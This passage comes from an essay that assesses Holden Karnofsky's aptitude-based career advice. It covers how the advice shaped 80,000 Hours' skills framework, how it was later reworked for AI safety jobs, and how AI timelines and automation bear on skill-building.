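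Karnofsky was a little worried about this too, but he thought his argument also applied to people who are good at their work without being exceptional. He reasoned that being good is still better than being okay, and that good workers get to know other good workers, who trust them and bring them opportunities, though he said he hadn't built a model of this.

The simple model from earlier suggests that Karnofsky was only partly right. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in one option and in the top 30 per cent in another. If the top 30 per cent produce twice the average, the better fit can be worth choosing even when the other option has up to twice the impact. If the gap is larger, they should choose the more important work. Someone who would produce ten times the average could accept up to a tenfold gap. The choice of work therefore matters more for people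 with a smaller advantage in their best option. They may still be safe choosing among Karnofsky's nine aptitudes if those are as close in value as he believed, but they have less room for error if he was wrong.

### What the world needs

Other people's skills matter as well. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) described applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism who thought they might do more good by staying where they were. He gave the example of someone who is the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database but might still be more useful as a mediocre graphic designer at an effective altruist organisation. *Intro to career choice* (Lizka, 2022), a reading list on the Forum, places West's post directly after Karnofsky's.

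The database expert is a counterexample to a literal reading of "minimise N". N is zero because nobody is more in demand for that particular skill, but hardly anyone needs it. Karnofsky's full advice mostly avoids this problem, because he limited it to aptitudes he thought useful and told people to consider supply and demand. He said less about what happens when too many people in the same community build the same aptitude.

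80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 and 4. If there is room for both in outreach, they should both do it. But if a group needs exactly one person in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, which produces 7 + 1 = 8 units. The reverse produces 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is a better researcher than he is.

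This works only if they coordinate. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie would add nothing by joining him and should do research instead. Todd faced a real case that was nearly as simple in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a man called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, and this was one factor in their decisions.

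Most people don't know who else is available or what those people would do otherwise, so 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the role where you would have the most impact individually, and adjusting if you learn something about your comparative advantage. West advised people to apply and let the hiring manager compare the candidates. Jay Bailey, a software engineer who commented on West's post, had been doing something similar. He considered himself a better engineer than writer, but his applications for engineering jobs in effective altruism had been unsuccessful, while he was winning small prizes in its writing contests. He wondered whether the community already had plenty of engineers, which he couldn't have learned from an on-track test at an ordinary software company.

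### Permission to carry on as before

One reader thought Karnofsky's post had probably done their life plans more harm than good. They had concluded from it that they could continue more or less as normal, with a slight focus on a few aptitudes. About six months later, they believed they should have worked out which skills would help the future go well and built those. They were suspicious of any career advice that leaves people doing roughly what they had already planned.

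The reader did see a case for the post as advice to a large group. If thousands of people try long shots such as startups, most will fail, and the community may be left with many people who have little to offer. But the reader didn't want this safer advice to hold back people who were willing to take bigger risks. The reader also admitted that they hadn't reread the post and were probably investing too little in their own skills on their new path.

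Someone who carries on as normal without testing an aptitude isn't really following Karnofsky's method. But the reader's interpretation was easy to reach, because Karnofsky explained at length how to find out whether you are good at something and wrote much less about how to tell whether anyone will need it.

Later writers made similar points. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* describes people new to effective altruism who wanted to work on climate change or gender equality because they had studied it and felt motivated. They concluded that they were a very good fit, so this must be their highest-impact option. The post argues that many had probably overestimated their fit or underestimated how much careers and causes differ in impact. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) went further, urging longtermists who prioritise impact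 to strongly consider working on AI or on things that will influence its development. They put their confidence at over 75 per cent and thought the main uncertainty was how AI compares with biological risks.

A commenter on the post about personal fit cited Karnofsky's aptitudes and agreed that some people would benefit from looking for high-impact careers first. But the commenter thought others would benefit from the opposite advice, especially those who are unsure which causes matter most or would be easy to replace in the ones that do. The commenter also noticed that people rarely give the same warning to those who took up studying the inner workings of AI models, or comparing causes, as a career because they already liked it.

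## How did the advice influence AI safety careers, and does it still apply?

The clearest influence of Karnofsky's post was on 80,000 Hours. In the organisation's 2021 reply on the Forum, a staff member said its five career categories were too high-level. Karnofsky's list was more specific and gave practical advice on assessing fit, and the staff member could imagine adapting some of it.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours launched a series on eight useful skill sets. It said that Karnofsky's post and discussions with him had partly inspired its focus on skills. It also focused on skills because it thought many readers were coming away from its site undervaluing career capital and trying to have an impact right away.

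| 80,000 Hours' skill set | Closest of Karnofsky's aptitudes |
|---|---|
| Policy and political skills | Politics and bureaucracy |
| Organisation-building | Organisation building; entrepreneurship |
| Research | Research on core longtermist topics; much of academia |
| Communicating ideas | Communication |
| Software and tech skills | Software engineering |
| Experience with an emerging power, especially China | None |
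| Engineering | None |
| Expertise relevant to a top problem | None |

The skills list in 80,000 Hours' newer *The most useful skills for making a difference* closely resembles Karnofsky's, except that it has no separate entries for community building and information security. The page also makes his point about variance, that the skills probably differ little in usefulness while a reader's fit for them varies a lot. It even illustrates hybrid skills with his example of a decent programmer who is also a decent manager.

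Two of the additions, knowledge of China and knowledge of a subject such as vaccinology, depart from his approach. They are useful mainly for particular problems, so a person choosing one has to think about causes first. They are also harder to apply to other problems if priorities change.

The post has also reached newcomers through courses and reading lists. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses, has used it in its AI governance course, and it appears in the Forum's introductory sequence on career choice. *Every forum post on EA career choice and job search* gives "aptitudes vs a cause" as its example of how people disagree about building a career.

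Other advisers took up the idea, but there seems to be no published survey or evaluation of whether it changed many careers. The evidence consists of a few comments on the post. One reader had shared it with their interns, another said it had helped them widen their job search, and the reader who felt it had given them permission to carry on as before thought it had probably done harm. Any effect might be hard to detect in a survey anyway, because Karnofsky often ended up encouraging people to do what they already wanted, and someone who takes that advice may look much the same as someone who never heard it.

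### From aptitudes to job openings

Karnofsky moved towards recommending particular jobs in AI. He has a personal interest in some of these recommendations because his wife, Daniela, is a co-founder and the president of the AI company Anthropic, and he joined the company in early 2025.

Karnofsky's February 2023 list covered AI safety research, information security, other roles at AI companies, government, politics and forecasting. He still thought it was bad to rush into one of these jobs if the fit was mediocre, and that people should, if necessary, build their skills outside AI and wait for a great fit. He liked information security partly because newcomers could learn it from the many security professionals who work on other things, which is the same reasoning as in his aptitude advice. He also thought it was reasonable to believe that people in the other roles at AI companies might do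 more harm than good by speeding up the technology.

Karnofsky's January 2024 list of openings was much more concrete. He looked for organisations with a strong AI focus and at least ten open roles on the 80,000 Hours job board, because he wanted established employers with fairly clear goals. He named the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and three fellowship programmes that lead into American policy jobs. He added METR, a smaller non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because he advised it and knew it well. In a footnote, he disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

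Karnofsky thought software engineers were especially valuable for these jobs, and that many of them wouldn't need AI experience. Project managers and researchers might find openings too. This is roughly what he had predicted in 2021. The UK institute didn't exist when he wrote the original post, but less than three years later it was looking for engineers who could have learned their skills almost anywhere. Job listings don't show who got the jobs, though, and applicants who had spent those years in AI may have had an advantage.

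By July 2025, Karnofsky thought the field had changed completely. In an interview recorded that month and released in October, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see. These included deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and stockpiling protective masks against pandemics. There was also work for lawyers and people who run organisations. Five years earlier, he said, funders had most wanted people who could start an organisation around a vague idea. Now, he said, most people could join an existing one, get a manager and a fair performance review, and find out whether their work had succeeded.

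In 2021, one reason to build an aptitude outside longtermism was that an ordinary job often gave better feedback than anything available within it. That reason no longer applies if an AI safety organisation can now tell a project manager how she is doing, because she can test her aptitude there while doing useful work.

Karnofsky still cared about fit. He advised people to gather several options that might plausibly be the best for impact and then choose the one where they would thrive, because he considered finer estimates of impact mostly noise. He still worried about people who force themselves into jobs they hate because of a theory about impact. But he no longer sounded patient with people concerned about AI who had never tried to get a job in the field, which he called "insane".

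Listeners had reason to be careful with this advice because Karnofsky's family had a stake in Anthropic, which Wiblin put in the interview at tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money, but that he didn't expect people to believe him or want them to take his views on trust. He also suggested that job seekers who rank employers by their number of openings should tilt the ranking towards non-profits, because otherwise they would look at too many companies.

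Karnofsky's conflict of interest matters most for his argument that a safety-minded company does good by competing at the frontier, because that argument is disputed and hard for an outsider to check. It matters less for his claim that AI safety now offers many ordinary jobs, which anyone can check against job listings.

### Is there still time to build skills?

When 80,000 Hours launched its skills series, it argued that career capital was important even for people working on urgent problems. For example, it said the decision to do a PhD in machine learning doesn't depend much on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level of capability). Two years later it narrowed its focus to AI, explaining that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involved the transition to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (80,000 Hours, 2025).

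In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described how his thinking had changed. The host, Qureshi (2026), dates the interview to 7 May 2026. The interview accompanied a rewritten edition of Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, published on 26 May according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. The title refers to the length of an average career, and some people had joked that he should call the book "8,000 Hours", about four years of full-time work.

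Todd was watching for the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. Each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and several years of progress might happen in one. In February 2026 he was shocked to hear forecasters he respected give a 10 per cent chance of AI research being automated within the year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Todd didn't commit to either figure. He considered a fast scenario with AGI around 2028 to 2030, a slower one in which automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s, and a plateau that might last several decades.

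The argument for moving quickly is that the danger is greatest if AGI arrives soon, because the world would be least prepared. Each person working on the risks would also make more difference. Someone who acts as if AGI is close and turns out to be wrong can usually find something else to do later, and will have built skills by working in the field. Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to go into AI around 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Many who did now hold senior positions in non-profits, research teams and governments, and he almost wished he had joined them.

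Todd's example is compatible with Karnofsky's belief that he would have gained little by going into AI at 23, since deep learning was visibly working by 2016. But it isn't entirely an argument for haste, because the people Todd had in mind have had ten years to become senior, and a newcomer in 2026 may not get as long.

A student who has just started college may not graduate by 2029, so she can do little about the fastest scenario, but she could be far more useful if AGI takes somewhat longer. This is the main argument for continuing to build skills. Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concluded that younger people should generally plan for somewhat longer timelines, while established people, who have less to gain from further training, can focus on shorter ones. Karnofsky wrote his post mainly for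 people early in their careers, so short timelines are a weaker objection to it than to the same advice given to a senior manager.

Todd described the best time to act as the year when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of AI work. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the point where the two curves cross depends on the units used to measure them. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, another year of preparation is worthwhile when it raises ability by a larger factor than leverage falls. For example, if leverage falls by a fifth each year, a year of training that makes someone 50 per cent more able raises their impact by 20 per cent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), but a later year that adds only 10 per cent lowers it by 12 per cent (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88).

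The same reasoning applies to the machine learning PhD. If it takes five years and there is a 60 per cent chance that the graduate will finish too late to help, the degree must make her 2.5 times as useful to be worth starting, leaving aside the work she gives up and anything useful she does along the way. If the chance of being too late is only 20 per cent, 1.25 times is enough. Timelines can therefore change whether the degree is worth starting. The claim from 2023 holds up better if the degree enormously increases what she can do, or if her doctoral research is itself work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours made a similar point in 2023, when it said that good ways of building career capital often involve working directly on an important problem.

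For people who want to move now, Todd described a process that can take a few months:

1. Take a crash course in the main risks, the views on timelines and the organisations involved.
2. Choose a broad way of contributing, such as operations, communication, policy or technical research.
3. Ask people in the field how someone with your skills could help, and what would put you in the best position for a particular job in three months.
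4. Apply widely to jobs and to fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and do a project that shows employers what you can do.

He warned that many of these jobs are very competitive. He advised people who get no offers to spend the next year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, including at a start-up, in government or while working on a different cause.

That fallback is very close to Karnofsky's method, and even the second step asks people to choose something like an aptitude. The main difference is that Karnofsky had people build the aptitude first and look for direct work once they were good at it, whereas Todd has them test the job market first. Applying takes a few months and may show people which skills employers lack. If they already have a usable skill, that seems a better start than several more years of preparation, but people without one may learn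 little from being rejected except that they need one.

Entering the field quickly carries other risks. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he saw any one person's work on AI as only slightly more likely to help than to harm, because there are so many conflicting considerations. He thought AI was probably the most important cause, but not by orders of magnitude, and he wouldn't want someone to give up an excellent opportunity to work on global poverty for mediocre AI work they disliked. He gave the example of GiveWell, whose success he believed had benefited AI safety considerably, even though people had told him it was crazy to work on charity evaluation if he understood AI.

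### Which aptitudes keep their value?

AI also threatens the method more directly, because it may learn to do the work someone is training for. Todd expected a skill to gain value if it is hard to automate, complements AI, produces something people would buy much more of at a lower price, and is slow for other workers to learn. He recommended starting from what is valuable today and adjusting for these factors, instead of looking for a skill that will still be safe in 40 years.

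Among Karnofsky's nine aptitudes, software engineering is the hardest test of whether his advice still applies. In 2021 he suggested a coding course followed by almost any software job. By 2026 AI agents were writing much of the code. Todd said engineers nevertheless felt busier than before, because each was in effect managing perhaps ten agents. Agents produced code faster than people could review it, so the ability to judge code had become more valuable.

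In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said AI was very good at software tasks that take several hours, but still a long way from being able to do most jobs. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had told him that AI tools were helping them and doing more and more on their own. He expected the parts of AI research that still needed people to become more valuable as AI took over the rest, because they would limit progress. He thought skills closely tied to building AI would probably keep gaining value until AGI had more or less arrived.

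That is encouraging for people who can already judge code, but less so for beginners, who have traditionally learned to recognise good code by writing the routine kind that agents can now produce. Todd expected many organisations to become more top-heavy, with more managers of AI agents and perhaps fewer junior staff. Experienced engineers can probably keep building on the aptitude, but beginners following the 2021 advice may find that getting a first job is now the hardest part.

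Automation also makes Karnofsky's on-track tests less informative. Raises and promotions show that an employer values someone's work today, but Todd's account of automation implies that they may continue until shortly before demand falls. He used bank tellers as an example. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more and teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell only when customers began banking on their phones, and a teller promoted just before then would have been on track by any ordinary standard.

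AI could leave people less time to react. Todd imagined a system that can do 0.5 per cent of a job and improves eightfold each year. It can do 4 per cent after one year, 32 per cent after two, and practically everything after three. He meant this only as an illustration, and thought technologists were often too quick to predict mass unemployment. But if progress in some jobs is anything like this, people need to ask what AI can do in their field as well as how their own career is going.

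Some of the other aptitudes look safer. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often named operations as one of their biggest shortages, and Todd also saw great need for people in communication and policy. Management and government work depend heavily on trust and on handling messy situations, which AI may take longer to master. But government jobs probably take a long time to have an impact, as Karnofsky noted in his 2023 list, so a young person who chooses politics because it resists automation is betting on longer AI timelines. Someone who learns to supervise coding agents may be useful within a year or two, but has less reason to expect the skill to last.
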